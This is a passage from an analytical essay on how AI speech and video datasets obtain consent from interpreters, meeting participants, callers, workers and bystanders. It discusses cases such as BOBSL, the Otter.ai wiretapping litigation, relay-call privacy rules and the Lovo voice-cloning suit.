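VoxPopuli mostly describes the politicians in its recordings. It counts 4,295 speakers in the transcribed part and gives the percentage who are women, but it doesn't count the interpreters. Interpreters probably account for most of the full dataset, which contains about 400,000 hours of speech in 23 languages, because each speech has one original and many interpretations.

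The Parliament's contracts with interpreters may give it the rights it needs, and it may be content for others to use the audio. In that case the dataset is lawful, and the interpreters are in the same position as performers who signed a buyout. The argument that the recordings are already public is still weaker for interpreters than for politicians. Politicians address the public in their own name and expect to be quoted, while interpreters speak so that listeners can follow the speech, and they can hardly keep their voices off the parliament's website.

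### Interpreters on British television

BOBSL, a dataset of British Sign Language, involved more permission, since it came from a partnership between the BBC and several universities. *BBC-Oxford British Sign Language Dataset* (Albanie, Varol and colleagues, 2021) describes 1,467 hours of programmes with 39 interpreters, broadcast between 2007 and 2020. Britain's broadcasting regulator requires a certain amount of accessible programming, and the BBC signs more than 5 per cent of its output. BOBSL turned footage made to give deaf viewers access to television into training data.

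The BBC's interpreters came from a contractor, Red Bee Media. Albanie and colleagues write that the company has indicated that "they and their staff are happy" for researchers to use the footage. The researchers do not describe how the company asked its staff, what it told them, or whether anyone declined. Nor do they explain what happened with interpreters who had left by 2021, when the oldest footage was 14 years old. An employer's assurance is weak evidence that each interpreter was free to refuse, even if all of them were happy with the use.

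BOBSL's arrangements for later changes of position are stronger. Researchers must sign a form before they receive the data, may use it only for non-commercial research, and must delete part or all of it if instructed. There was no comparable way to recall MS-Celeb-1M. The BOBSL paper does not extend the duty of deletion to models already trained on the footage. It also refers to a possible change of position by the company and its staff together, so it is unclear whether one interpreter alone could trigger a deletion.

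The team gave everyone else in the footage, including presenters and actors who had chosen to appear on national television, more protection than it gave the interpreters. It cropped each picture to a square around the interpreter, removed the sound, and used software to find and blur faces in the programme behind. The software blurred nearly 225,000 appearances of a face across 170 hours of video. The interpreters' faces stayed visible because facial expression and mouth movements carry meaning in sign languages. The researchers also used face software to identify the interpreter in each programme, so that they could test their systems on interpreters who were not in the training data.

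### Public briefings in Hong Kong

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), working in Hong Kong, built a dataset nearly as large without a broadcaster's help. For *Think in Latent Thoughts*, they took about 1,300 hours of video from YouTube, mostly government and Legislative Council briefings with an interpreter in view throughout. They cut it into 432,000 clips, transcribed the speech with OpenAI's Whisper, and paired each sentence with the signing. The videos show 14 interpreters, for an average of about 94 hours each. When the team trained its system on the whole collection instead of a 30-hour sample, its BLEU score, a measure of translation quality, rose from 21.15 to 30.22.

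Jiang and colleagues give the same reasons as many makers of scraped datasets: the videos are public, the purpose is non-commercial research, and they claim no ownership of the footage. They do not report asking the interpreters, the government or the council for permission. Anyone who appears in the videos can opt out by asking for removal.

The removal procedure suits a person who appears once. The person sends a request identifying the video and the time range, and the team deletes those clips from future versions. An average interpreter in this dataset appears in about 31,000 clips. The team could spare interpreters this work, since it has already estimated how many different signers there are. It could also have asked the government's press office to forward a letter to each of the 14 people who worked at official briefings.

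Jiang and colleagues promise to blur every face in their planned public release, including the interpreter's, and to ban attempts to identify anyone. Blurring would remove much of the signing's grammar, since raised eyebrows can turn a signed statement into a question. It would also give little protection, because the team plans to publish the identifier and time of each source video. Anyone could open the original on YouTube and see the face.

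### Collections that asked

For *MockConf*, Javorský, Bojar and Yvon (2025) recorded student interpreters at practice conferences in a university course. One student played a celebrity and gave a speech, and others interpreted it between Czech and English, French, German or Spanish. The researchers then asked each student for permission to publish. The student could refuse, allow only the transcript, or allow both the transcript and the voice recording.

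The team included a recording only if both the speaker and the interpreter had agreed, which left 39 recordings lasting about seven hours. The students allowed the team to publish both voice and text for 26 of them (4 hours 43 minutes), but only transcripts for the other 13 (2 hours 18 minutes). A single yes-or-no question might have lost the team those 13 recordings, or pushed some students into publishing their voices.

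The team also had a roughly equal amount of material for which only one of the two students had consented. Requiring everyone's consent therefore roughly halved what it could publish, even in a small group who studied together. The loss would probably be greater at an international conference with strangers, relay interpreters and a corporate client.

When one student consented and the other refused, Javorský and colleagues exclude the recording from the study but reserve it for creating training data in future. They do not explain how they would treat the student who refused. They may plan to use only the consenting student's half, or they may regard the students' choices as covering publication but not training. In the second case, a student who chose "no consent" could still end up in a training set. The choices concern which material the team may publish, and the students were told only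 that it would be used for research.

Javorský and colleagues call their dataset fully anonymised because they removed names, though it includes more than four hours of students' voices. They also do not report whether anyone assured the students, as Becerra and colleagues did in Madrid, that refusing would not affect their course.

Two studies from November 2026 were more cautious about voices. Ding's 26 interpreters had given written consent for their data to be used and shared without their names, including for future research. Ding still withheld the audio from public release because a voice is a biometric identifier and the consent form did not explicitly cover releasing it. Other researchers can apply for access, which requires a signed agreement and a review by their own ethics committee. This is the right way to read a form that leaves a question open. Most of the teams described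 so far would have had to leave out some of their data if they had read their permissions as strictly.

Even so, Ding calls the audio available to those researchers "de-identified", which is hard to reconcile with treating a voice as an identifier. Ding and a colleague scored the performances and knew some of the participants professionally. Ding acknowledges that they could have recognised a voice despite the coded files. Other researchers who train or work with interpreters in the same language pair could also recognise one.

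Zhang and Nakamura (2026) had consent from all seven interpreters in their study, *Modeling Perceived Promptness in Simultaneous Interpreting from Quality, Structure, and Timing Signals*, but decided not to release the recordings, the word-for-word transcripts or the list linking interpreters to codes, because people might identify someone in so small a group. They plan to publish only ratings, timings and software. They treat a transcript as a risk in itself, whereas for the Czech students it was the safer option. Both can be right, since a transcript from seven professionals at known events reveals more than one from a class exercise.

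Zhang and Nakamura's system predicts how promptly an interpreter seems to keep up. Interpreters have particular reason to fear that a client could use something similar to choose whom to hire. Zhang and Nakamura warn against using their system for hiring, certification or ranking. There is good reason to heed the warning, because the two experts whose ratings they used gave the same promptness score to only about half of the segments.

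| Collection | Interpreters | What the researchers report about their agreement | Who can get the recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoxPopuli, Wang and colleagues | Not counted | Nothing | Anyone |
| BOBSL, Albanie and colleagues | 39 | The employer indicated that its staff were happy with research use | Researchers who sign a form |
| Hong Kong briefings, Jiang and colleagues | 14 | Nothing; removal on request | Public release planned, with blurred faces |
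| MockConf, Javorský and colleagues | Students | Each chose no, partial or full consent | Anyone, where both people agreed to publish the voice |
| English–Chinese comparison, Ding | 26 | Written consent that did not cover public release of voices | Researchers who apply |
| Promptness study, Zhang and Nakamura | 7 | Informed consent to use of the recordings | No release |

In these six cases, the teams that asked each interpreter have the smallest collections. This may be because of cost, or because teams that download public video can often skip ethics review. The Hong Kong case suggests that this difference in review matters more than the makers of large datasets tend to admit, because contacting 14 people is less work than contacting Ding's 26.

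### Relay calls in the United States

American law protects calls made through telecommunications relay services much more strictly than other interpreted conversations. These services let people who are deaf, hard of hearing or deafblind, or who have a speech disability, use the telephone. In a video relay call, a deaf person signs to an interpreter, who speaks to the other party and signs the reply. In a captioned call, a hard-of-hearing person speaks and reads the other party's words in captions that a human assistant or speech recognition software produces. A federal fund pays the companies that provide these services.

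Hearing people can make a phone call without a stranger listening, so Congress required that an equivalent service protect the privacy of what callers say. The Federal Communications Commission's order *In the Matter of CaptionCall, LLC* (2024) explains the rules. Companies and human assistants may not disclose what people say in a relayed conversation or keep a record of it after the call ends. The rule applies whatever the company wants the record for, even if the caller doesn't object.

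The order settled an investigation into CaptionCall, a captioned-call provider, and its parent company, Sorenson Communications. CaptionCall had told the FCC that it kept call content after calls ended. It had also claimed money from the federal fund for calls that did not qualify. The companies agreed to repay $12 million to the fund, pay a $5 million penalty, give up claims to almost $13.7 million and spend at least $4 million on privacy and data protection. Because the settlement also covers the billing, these sums do not show what value the FCC placed on the retained conversations.

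CaptionCall found the problem through a compliance programme it set up after an earlier settlement in 2021. Callers had no way to discover it, just as interpreters cannot tell what a client does with a recording. A rule against keeping the content is easier to check than a rule about how it is used, because an inspector only needs to find that the files exist.

The rule keeps some of the best recordings from AI developers. Video relay calls show deaf people signing about ordinary life, alongside an interpreter's speech, and captioned calls contain natural telephone speech. Relay companies also have a motive to train AI on the calls, since better recognition software would let them employ fewer assistants. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy group, wants companies to get consent before training AI on such material.

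A consent requirement would have to specify who must agree. Captioned calls transcribe the other party's words, and that person may be a daughter or a pharmacist who never signed up for the service. The customer cannot consent for them. A recording of a video relay call would also include the interpreter, whose employer would be the one asking for consent. Customers may have no other convenient way to make a call, so their consent would be freely given only if the company offered exactly the same service to those who refused.

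Some would go further and keep the ban, because allowing consent could weaken a protection that now requires nothing of callers. Supporters of an exception argue that callers suffer when software misunderstands them, and that some would gladly contribute recordings to improve it. A company could instead invite volunteers to make separate practice calls with someone who has also agreed to be recorded. The company would get less data, but the recordings would not include anyone's real conversation with a doctor.

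The settlement order's definition of user data could matter if the rules ever change. It covers call content, as audio and text, but excludes information the company has aggregated, de-identified or anonymised. Developers routinely remove names before training, so a company might argue that recordings without names fall outside the definition. The best reply is Ding's reason for withholding audio, which is that the voice itself can identify the caller.

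### Deaf researchers' objections

Even if the interpreters consent, datasets such as BOBSL are open to the objection that they represent a language mainly through people who are translating into it. In 2024 Aashaka Desai and other deaf researchers reviewed 101 recent papers on sign-language AI. They criticised the field for using unrepresentative datasets and for pursuing what hearing researchers find convenient or think important. Television interpreting is convenient for researchers because it comes with subtitles and a fixed camera.

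Albanie and colleagues, whose team included specialists in sign linguistics, acknowledge many of the problems. All 39 interpreters use the same formal style, with little of the regional variation found in British Sign Language. Everything they sign is a translation from English, and interpreted language tends to be less varied than what people produce themselves. Interpreters may also leave out information that viewers can see on the screen. The team found a few signs no longer considered appropriate and expects that others remain in the data.

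These faults matter little in software that helps people search signed programmes, but much more in software that generates signing, because deaf viewers would have to watch a figure that signs like a television interpreter and sometimes uses an offensive sign. A broadcaster might also replace interpreters with a figure trained on their signing. Permission for "research purposes" does not distinguish between these uses, although an interpreter could reasonably welcome one and refuse the other.

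Researchers often justify sign-language datasets by their benefit to deaf people, as the SIGMA-ASL team did in its consent form. Albanie and colleagues warn against assuming that hearing researchers and deaf people want the same things. They report that deaf people have shown particular interest in searching signed video and in giving signed commands to devices that now respond to speech. They also note that earlier sign-language technology was of limited practical use. An interpreter who agrees to be recorded because the project will help deaf people has been misinformed if deaf people did not ask for it.

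Some of this criticism implies that the deaf community should have a say in how developers use its language, whatever individual interpreters have agreed to. Many interpreters are hearing, and a system trained on them will affect deaf people far more than it affects the interpreters. But no single body can consent on behalf of a language, and a veto by one organisation could block a tool that other deaf people want. A more workable approach is to give deaf researchers a share in choosing a project's purpose and data. Takaki and colleagues, whose team in Japan included a Deaf member, went some way towards this.

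Recording deaf signers directly also produces a different kind of dataset. Albanie and colleagues count 249 signers in the British Sign Language Corpus, an earlier collection that researchers filmed for the purpose. That is more than six times as many as in BOBSL, but the corpus has only 125 hours of footage, less than a tenth as much. A team that needs the larger collection for training could still test its system on the smaller one to find out whether software trained on interpreters understands deaf people.

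## Meetings, calls and workplaces where notice stands in for consent

Television interpreters know they are on camera, even if nobody told them about the dataset. People in an online meeting may know only that a colleague's software is taking notes, and a restaurant's customers may not realise that another company's software has answered the phone. The person who agreed to these recordings is often not the person whose voice is in them.

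### How one agreement covers several people

Suppose a letting agent uses an AI notetaker, software that records and transcribes meetings, on a video call with a tenant and a plumber. When the agent accepted the software company's terms months ago, they probably promised to get permission from everyone else on their calls. The company relies on that promise to record all three people. If the agent has forgotten it, the tenant and the plumber get no explanation and no chance to refuse.

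American law partly supports this arrangement. The federal Wiretap Act generally lets someone record a conversation if one participant consents, and many states have the same rule. Others, including California, require everyone's consent. Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls* advises users to tell everyone about the notetaker and get their explicit agreement. Lawmakers wrote these recording laws to control who may listen in or record, not whether a software company may train a model on the result. Under the GDPR, the agent's acceptance would not count as the tenant's consent, so the company would need another legal basis for using the tenant's words.

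### What Otter asks, and whom

Otter.ai, a California company with more than 25 million users, makes a notetaker for Zoom, Google Meet and Microsoft Teams. It joins the meeting as an extra participant and sends the conversation to Otter as people speak. The complaint in *Brewer v. Otter.ai* (2025) used the company's help pages and privacy policy to describe how the notetaker worked by default.

| Person in the meeting | What Otter asked or told them by default |
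|---|---|
| Account holder who uses the notetaker | To get any necessary permission from the others |
| Host without an Otter account | To let the notetaker join and record |
| Host who has linked a meeting account to Otter | Possibly nothing for that meeting |
| Everyone else | Nothing, though the notetaker joined as a participant |

Otter could notify participants before a meeting, but only if the account holder had switched that setting on. During the meeting, only the host could disable the notetaker. The lawyers contrast this with a rival, Read.ai, which lets anyone in the conversation stop the recording.

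In its privacy policy of September 2024, Otter disclosed that it trained its AI on "de-identified audio recordings" and on transcripts, which it acknowledged might contain personal information. Otter promised to get explicit permission before anyone reviewed a particular recording by hand, but one person's permission covered everyone else on the call. A user could give it, for example, by ticking a box when rating a transcript.

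Brewer's lawyers object that Otter does not explain publicly how it de-identifies audio. Removing names would leave the voice, which Ding treated as an identifier when withholding the interpreters' recordings. It would also leave whatever people said about themselves.

The policy was equally hard to follow on how long Otter kept recordings. ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026) explains that a reader had to connect two separate passages, one where Otter wrote that it kept data for as long as its purposes required, and another where it listed training its AI as a purpose. Training has no obvious end date. The people on the call were even less likely to work this out, because the notetaker did not give them a link to the policy.

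### The lawsuit against Otter

Justin Brewer, a Californian without an Otter account, took part in a Zoom meeting on 24 February 2025 in which someone else used Otter's notetaker. He sued Otter on 15 August on behalf of people without accounts whose conversations it had captured in the previous two years. He accuses Otter of recording "deceptively and surreptitiously" (Michigan Public, 2025).

The complaint's facts support a narrower accusation. Brewer claims he had no reason to suspect that Otter itself, rather than the person using it, would keep his words and train its software on them. He does not claim that he failed to see the notetaker, which joined the meeting as a participant. The narrower accusation is more persuasive because a visible notetaker gives notice of recording but not of training.

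The court combined Brewer's case with three similar ones. In the combined complaint, the plaintiffs also allege that Otter took screenshots and computed voiceprints to recognise speakers across meetings. If so, BIPA would require a written release from anyone it protects.

Otter answered that it is not a third party listening in, because it only provides a service to the account holder or host. It also argued that the plaintiffs had suffered no concrete injury, which federal courts require to hear a case. Otter's first argument has some force, because a company that makes tape recorders is not eavesdropping on the meetings its customers record.

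*Otter.ai faces skeptical US judge in bid to dismiss privacy litigation* (Miller, 2026) reports that Judge Eumi K. Lee told the parties at a hearing on 3 August 2026 that she was "not persuaded" that the plaintiffs lacked an injury. Ten days later she let the main wiretapping claims and the Illinois voiceprint claims proceed, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains that, on the third-party question, she found the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Otter kept conversations and used them for its own commercial purposes, including developing AI models. The maker of a tape recorder, by contrast, does not keep a copy of the tape. On this reasoning, a company that only transcribed meetings for its customers would have a much better defence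 than one that also trained on them.

The plaintiffs rely on training for their federal claim too. Under the Wiretap Act, one participant's consent does not protect a company that intercepts a conversation to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong such as invasion of privacy). The plaintiffs say Otter's purpose was to take their speech for its own models. O'Connell writes in *Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability* that Lee found this plausible.

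The judge dismissed the claims that Otter had gained unauthorised access to the plaintiffs' computers. She let the general claim of invasion of privacy proceed only for a plaintiff who described a call with a medical provider, because the others had merely called their conversations "sensitive". She allowed the plaintiffs to rewrite most of the dismissed claims.

The order did not settle whether Otter broke the law. At this stage a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. O'Connell, who runs a consultancy for wealth managers, overstates the order when he writes that the court held such a company can be a "liable eavesdropper", though he adds that the order is not a verdict. He writes that the federal law allows damages of $10,000 per violation or $100 a day, whichever is greater, and that the Californian one allows $5,000 per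 violation. With thousands of people in the proposed class, Otter has a strong reason to settle before a court decides whether it broke the law.

People who do have an account can find it harder to sue. In September 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed a suit over voiceprints on Meta's messaging platforms. According to Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'*, the judge found that the plaintiff had agreed to Meta's use of his data when he signed up. He may have agreed without reading the terms, as most people did when they joined the fictional network NameDrop. The consent was still legally his own, though it may have been no better informed than Brewer's silence.

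### Notetakers that nobody can see

In July 2026 a plaintiff sued Granola, whose notetaker does not appear in the meeting. Bleicher and Landis (2026) explain in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* that, according to the complaint, the notetaker captures sound from the user's microphone and speakers, and Granola advertises that no bot is visible. Users can turn on a chat message or a watermark that tells others about the notetaker. On some plans, Granola allegedly trains on anonymised meeting data unless the customer opts out, and people without an account cannot opt out. The plaintiff's argument is stronger than Brewer's on one point, because people who don't know that a notetaker is running cannot object or leave.

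Some people have enough power to refuse recording. PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (2026) relays a New York Times report that corporate lawyers have begun removing AI notetakers before meetings start. A job applicant or junior employee could do the same, but might worry about how it would look.

The law firm MoFo suggests that makers of notetakers show a notice before recording begins, disclose any AI training, and consider letting any participant pause or remove the software. These measures would improve the notice, but a pause button would be of little use to someone whose manager had started the notetaker. MoFo also advises organisations to consider contracts that limit how the provider may use meeting data, including for AI training. Such limits protect everyone on the call without requiring any of them to object.

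A company that still wants to train on meetings could use only the meetings where everyone has agreed. Javorský and colleagues applied a rule like this to their student interpreters and lost about half their material. Leaving out only the people who refused would be harder, since the software would have to tell their voices apart from everyone else's, possibly by computing voiceprints they had not agreed to.

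### "Recorded for training purposes"

Companies have long told callers that they may record a call "for quality and training purposes". Most callers presumably imagine a supervisor playing the call to a new employee. A company that trained speech recognition software on the call could claim that its announcement was literally true. But the announcement does not meet the standard of informed consent, because the caller has not learned what kind of training it is, who will do it or how long they will keep the recording.

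A woman who phoned a Chipotle restaurant heard an even shorter announcement, that the call "will be recorded", and a voice agent made by SoundHound, a speech technology company, took the call. Bleicher and Landis describe her suit, *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, which alleges that SoundHound transcribed the conversation, collected her name and credit card details, kept the information to improve its AI models, and shared call data with outside contractors.

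SoundHound's general practice is better documented than most because the plaintiff quotes the company's privacy policy, which discloses that SoundHound uses conversational data to improve its services and shares some information with partners. That it used her call in this way is still an allegation. Such a policy does little for callers, who would have to know that SoundHound was on the line before they could look it up.

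Courts disagree about when a company that handles calls for another business counts as an outsider. In August 2025 Judge Susan Illston let a suit go ahead against ConverseNow, which makes voice assistants for restaurants such as Domino's, according to Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025). The plaintiff had ordered a pizza by phone, and her call had allegedly passed through ConverseNow's servers. Some judges treat such a company as an extension of the restaurant unless it uses the calls for itself. Illston asked instead whether it was capable of doing so. Her test suits callers better, since they can read a contract or privacy policy but cannot see how the company used their calls.

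In November 2025 another federal court in California refused to dismiss claims against Invoca, whose software handles customer calls, according to Holland & Knight (2026). In its review of such cases, the law firm notes that plaintiffs often stress that nobody disclosed the AI company's part in the call and that the company could use the data to improve its own models.

A dental company's patient fared worse under federal law when she complained that nobody had told her AI tools were monitoring her calls. JD Supra's *Key ECPA decision outlines important exceptions to the Wiretap Act* reports that the court dismissed her claim under an exception for communication providers acting in the ordinary course of business. The tools helped sort calls and schedule appointments. If a provider used patients' speech to train an unrelated product, a court might be less willing to call that ordinary business.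 Bleicher and Landis note that the Chipotle customer sued only under state law, probably to stay in state court, where the requirements for showing an injury can be looser.

These cases would be easier to avoid than to win. A restaurant could announce: "An AI system made by SoundHound is taking your order, and SoundHound will keep this call to train its software. Press 1 to speak to a person and keep your call out of training." That takes about ten seconds and gives callers a real choice. A longer announcement would irritate people ordering food, but the restaurant could avoid needing one by forbidding SoundHound to train on its customers' calls. The FCC already imposes a stricter rule on relay services for deaf callers, barring them from keeping conversations at all.

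### People who film their own work

Robot developers want video from the viewpoint of someone using their hands. *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026) presents 10,124 hours of it, which the San Francisco company Hub Labs collected from 12,227 people. The contributors strapped phones to their heads and filmed themselves laying bricks, sewing garments, repairing phones or cleaning hotels. Half recorded less than 22 minutes each. Hub Labs plans to reach 100,000 hours.

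The contributors knew more than Brewer did. They made the recordings for this purpose, were paid (Amirian and colleagues give no rate), and agreed that Hub Labs could use the recordings to train and evaluate AI and robotics systems. The researchers state that a company collected the data, "not as an institutional human-subjects study". No ethics committee therefore had to ask how Hub Labs explained the project.

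Hub Labs publishes the videos under the open licence CC BY 4.0, which permits commercial use. It approves access requests automatically and sets no end date. Its documentation lists no unsuitable uses and describes no procedure for contributors who change their minds.

Amirian and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on the recordings "may automate parts of the trades shown", and add that the contributors agreed to this use. But an electrician could agree to "train robotics systems" without realising that the robots might one day do electrical work. One more sentence in the agreement would have made this clear. The prospect of automation could matter more than any risk to privacy to someone who earned a small fee for 20 minutes of filming.

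Hub Labs removes sound, location and names, but gives each contributor a code that links all their videos. Researchers need the code to avoid testing a robot on the same people it learned from. It would also make withdrawal easy, because Hub Labs could find all of a person's files at once. But a colleague who recognises one workshop can find everything else the contributor filmed.

More than four-fifths of the footage comes from workplaces, and Amirian and colleagues describe agreement only from the person wearing the phone. A self-employed tailor can film the workshop without anyone else's permission, but a line worker in a food factory may be showing the employer's methods, and a builder may be filming a customer's house. Hairdressers, barbers and nail technicians contributed 415 hours, and their work is hard to film without including a customer.

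### How freely employees agree

In *HABIT* (2026), Song, Jeong and colleagues recorded people working beside a two-armed robot so that robots could learn to hand things over and keep out of the way. The team, from the robotics company Config and the Korean university KAIST, filmed 164 hours with five cameras. The people in the videos were about ten full-time employees whom the team's institution had hired and trained to collect data.

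The consent process was one of the more thorough among dataset projects. The employees signed a form that disclosed the public release under CC BY 4.0, the cameras, the physical risks and the chance that someone would identify them. It also warned that nobody could recall copies after release. The team promised in writing that refusing or withdrawing would not affect anyone's job or performance evaluation, and gave employees a contact outside their reporting line. Employees earned their normal salary, and those who wore a head camera worked for 45 minutes and rested for 15.

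The ethics review was entirely internal. One of the three reviewers was the principal investigator, who had submitted the project. The second was a senior leader from outside the data collection team, and the third checked data security. A university ethics board might have reached the same conclusions, but its members would not have depended on the dataset's success.

The promise about refusal is useful, but it offers limited protection to people whose job is to be recorded. Song and colleagues do not say what other work someone who refused would have done. European data protection authorities consider employees' consent unreliable in most situations because the employer has so much power over them. In Illinois, by contrast, BIPA accepts a release that an employee signs as a condition of employment.

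Recording can be harder to refuse when the request comes after someone has taken the job. Someone who applies for a job collecting robot data can compare it with other jobs before accepting. Someone who has sewn shirts in the same factory for ten years has much more to lose by refusing when a manager hands out head cameras. A factory could reduce the pressure by having a third party collect the answers, so that managers aren't told who refused. Managers could still tell by seeing who wore a camera, unless the workers who refused also wore one that was switched off.

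Companies now film manual work on a large scale. Amirian and colleagues list *Egocentric-100K*, a 2025 dataset from Build AI with 100,405 hours of manual labour filmed by cameras on workers' heads. Build AI reports an average of 7.06 hours per worker, which implies about 14,200 workers. It published the videos under a licence that permits commercial use. The people in India whom Hadid interviewed in 2026 were filming housework at home for similar purposes, but they could stop without asking a supervisor.

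### Blurring, cutting and deleting bystanders

A head camera records whoever stands in front of it. The most careful treatment of these people comes from *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues, 2025), a study of how infants learn to recognise things like cups and chairs. It uses video of 87 mealtimes, recorded at home with no researcher present, from cameras that 14 infants aged 7 to 11 months wore on headbands.

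Researchers at Indiana University explained the study to parents in the laboratory and left them alone to decide. After the recording, a researcher reviewed the video with the parent and deleted anything the parent wanted removed. A university ethics board had approved the procedure. The parents could consent for themselves and their babies but not for visitors or people at the park, and Ramirez and colleagues write that the images contain "faces of unconsented individuals". They conclude that sharing the raw videos would be unethical, and their protocol does not allow it. They plan to deposit only videos with masked faces or no identifiable faces in a research archive, and other researchers will need approval from their own ethics boards to use them.

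Hub Labs had far more video and relied on software to find bystanders. Its models inspected one frame every two to six seconds for children, other people's faces and private text such as documents or number plates. If the models flagged a child even once, the company cut that moment and five seconds on either side. It made the same cut when they flagged a face or text in consecutive inspected frames. If they flagged a face or text in only one frame, it withheld the whole segment. Cutting protects bystanders better than blurring because it also removes their clothes and surroundings. But the models could miss a face that appeared for one second between inspected frames.

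| | HubEgo-100K, Amirian and colleagues | HABIT, Song and colleagues | Infant study, Ramirez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who agreed | 12,227 paid contributors | About ten employees, in writing | Parents |
| Ethics review | None as a human-subjects study | Internal, by three reviewers | University ethics board |
| Faces | Software cuts out other people's | Blurred for public release | Masked before sharing |
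| Deletion | No procedure described | Within 14 business days of a request | Parents could delete video before its use |
| Who can get the video | Anyone | Anyone | Researchers with ethics approval |

Hub Labs' documentation doesn't report any measurement of how often its filter fails. It lists several known sources of error in the dataset, but not missed faces. The closest evidence is Hong and colleagues' audit of CommonPool, which counted images with unblurred faces but not the share of all faces that the software had missed. Most of those faces were also tiny, whereas a customer in a barber's chair is close to the camera.

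Hub Labs could measure its failure rate by having people watch a random sample of 500 episodes. Episodes average about eight minutes, so this would take roughly 70 hours. If even one episode in 1,000 still showed a stranger's face, the first release would contain about 70 such episodes.

The HABIT team found that blurring faces in its training videos had almost no effect on the robot model's performance. The employees had agreed to appear unblurred, but the researchers blurred their faces and trained the model on each version. Over 120 trials, the model succeeded 91 times with the original videos and 95 times with the blurred ones. The results differed by no more than one trial in 20 on any task. The robot learned from posture and arm movements, so the result would not carry over to sign language. For robot training, though, it removes the main argument for releasing unblurred faces.

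People who know the employees in the videos can still recognise them after blurring. HABIT shows about ten employees of one institution, and the team deliberately left their body shape, clothing and gestures visible. An employee who changes their mind can write to a dedicated address, and the team will remove the videos from its own copies of HABIT and from its internal training data. The team does not promise to retrain or replace existing models.

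Deletion on request works for these employees because they know that the dataset exists, but a customer who walked past a contributor's phone does not. A customer who found out would have to search more than 70,000 episodes, which have no sound or place names, for the one they appear in.

### Glasses and devices in the home

In homes, the person who buys or tests a device usually decides for everyone else. In 2022 MIT Technology Review reported that images from development versions of the Roomba, iRobot's robot vacuum cleaner, had appeared in private online groups. Workers in Venezuela who labeled the images for AI training had posted them, including one of a woman on a toilet. iRobot said that the people who took the machines home had signed agreements to send video for training and were responsible for keeping anything sensitive, including children, out of view. The company thus gave testers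 the same task that Otter gives its account holders.

Smart speakers are meant to record only after someone says a wake word such as "Alexa", but they sometimes start recording by mistake. In a class action against Amazon, the plaintiffs argue that the company keeps and uses these accidental recordings even after confirming that nobody was addressing the device. They also say that deleting a recording does not always delete its transcript, and that Amazon's security measures cover only a small percentage of the employees and contractors with access to Alexa data. The judge pointed out that Amazon had disclosed during registration that accidental recordings occur. That is a fair answer to the person who registered the speaker, but a guest or a child in the same room never saw the disclosure. Regulators have also taken action over recordings from voice assistants.

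Wearable cameras and microphones raise the same problem in public. Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says* reports that a man sued Meta in October 2026, alleging that its AI glasses had recorded several of his conversations although he had not said the trigger words. He owns the glasses, so Meta may reply that he accepted its terms, an argument that succeeded in the voiceprint case. The people he was talking to have a better legal argument but are less likely to be able to use it. If the allegation is true, they did not hear a trigger word either, and without an account they cannot check what Meta holds. Meta would also struggle to delete their speech on request, because it has no record of who they were.

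## What courts and regulators have decided

No court has yet decided whether the allegation by the man who sued Meta over its glasses is true. Most lawsuits over recordings end before a court decides whether the allegations are true. In the United States, the defendant usually begins by asking the judge to dismiss the case, as Otter did, and the judge rules without testing the facts. If the case continues, the two sides exchange documents, and either can ask for summary judgment, a decision without a trial. Many cases settle along the way, usually without any admission of fault.

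Court files are some of the best evidence of how companies obtain consent, because they include messages and contracts that the companies would not have published. They are poor evidence of how common a practice is, because a case depends on someone finding out about the use, recognising their own voice or face and hiring a lawyer. That is far easier for a well-known broadcaster than for one of the 4,700 speakers in the Kenyan project. Judges also usually ask whether a person agreed rather than whether they understood what they were agreeing to.

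### What Lovo told two voice actors

Lovo, a company in Berkeley, California, sold subscriptions to software that reads text aloud in synthetic voices. Two New York voice actors, Linnea Sage and Paul Lehrman, sued it in May 2024, alleging that it had cloned their voices. Federal judge J. Paul Oetken's *Opinion and Order* (2025), which ruled on Lovo's request to dismiss the case, recounts the actors' version in detail.

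In October 2019 someone using the name "tomlsg" contacted Sage on Fiverr, a website where clients hire freelancers. The actors allege that this was Tom Lee, one of Lovo's founders. Sage asked what the recordings were for, and he replied that they were test scripts for radio advertisements that would "only be consumed internally, so will not require rights of any sort". When she asked him to confirm that nobody would broadcast them, he gave the same answer. Lovo paid her $400.

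In May 2020, an anonymous Fiverr user, whom Lovo's lawyers later identified as a Lovo employee, contacted Lehrman and told him that the recordings were for internal, academic research only. Lehrman asked for a guarantee that Lovo would not use the scripts for anything else and for confirmation that it would not rearrange them. He received both before he delivered anything, and Lovo paid him $1,200.

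Both actors asked in advance what their recordings were for and got the answers in writing. But neither knew what speech synthesis was, so they asked about scripts and broadcasts, not about a model that could generate any speech in their voices.

In July 2023 Lehrman and Sage listened to an episode of the podcast *Deadline Strike Talk* whose synthetic narrator sounded like Lehrman. They found that Lovo was selling his voice as "Kyle Snow" and Sage's as "Sally Coleman". Lovo had also played one of Sage's original recordings next to the clone in a 2020 presentation to investors. After the actors' lawyers wrote to the company, it confirmed that it had made both voices from the Fiverr recordings and called the use "fully permissioned". It also said that the voices had sold very little and that it had removed them. The actors dispute that it removed them.

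### Which of the actors' claims survived

In July 2025 Oetken let some claims continue and dismissed the rest.

| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Continued | The chat messages set out the recordings, the price and the limits on use |
| Commercial use of a voice without written consent, under New York's Civil Rights Law | Continued | The law's word "voice" covers a recognisable clone |
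| Misleading customers, under New York consumer law | Continued | Lovo promised subscribers full commercial rights to the voices |
| Copyright in Sage's recording, played to investors | Continued | Lovo had not bought the commercial rights that Fiverr offered |
| Copyright, for training on the recordings | Dismissed, with permission to try again | The actors had not explained what training involves |
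| Copyright, for the clones' speech | Dismissed | Copyright in a recording does not cover a new recording that imitates it |
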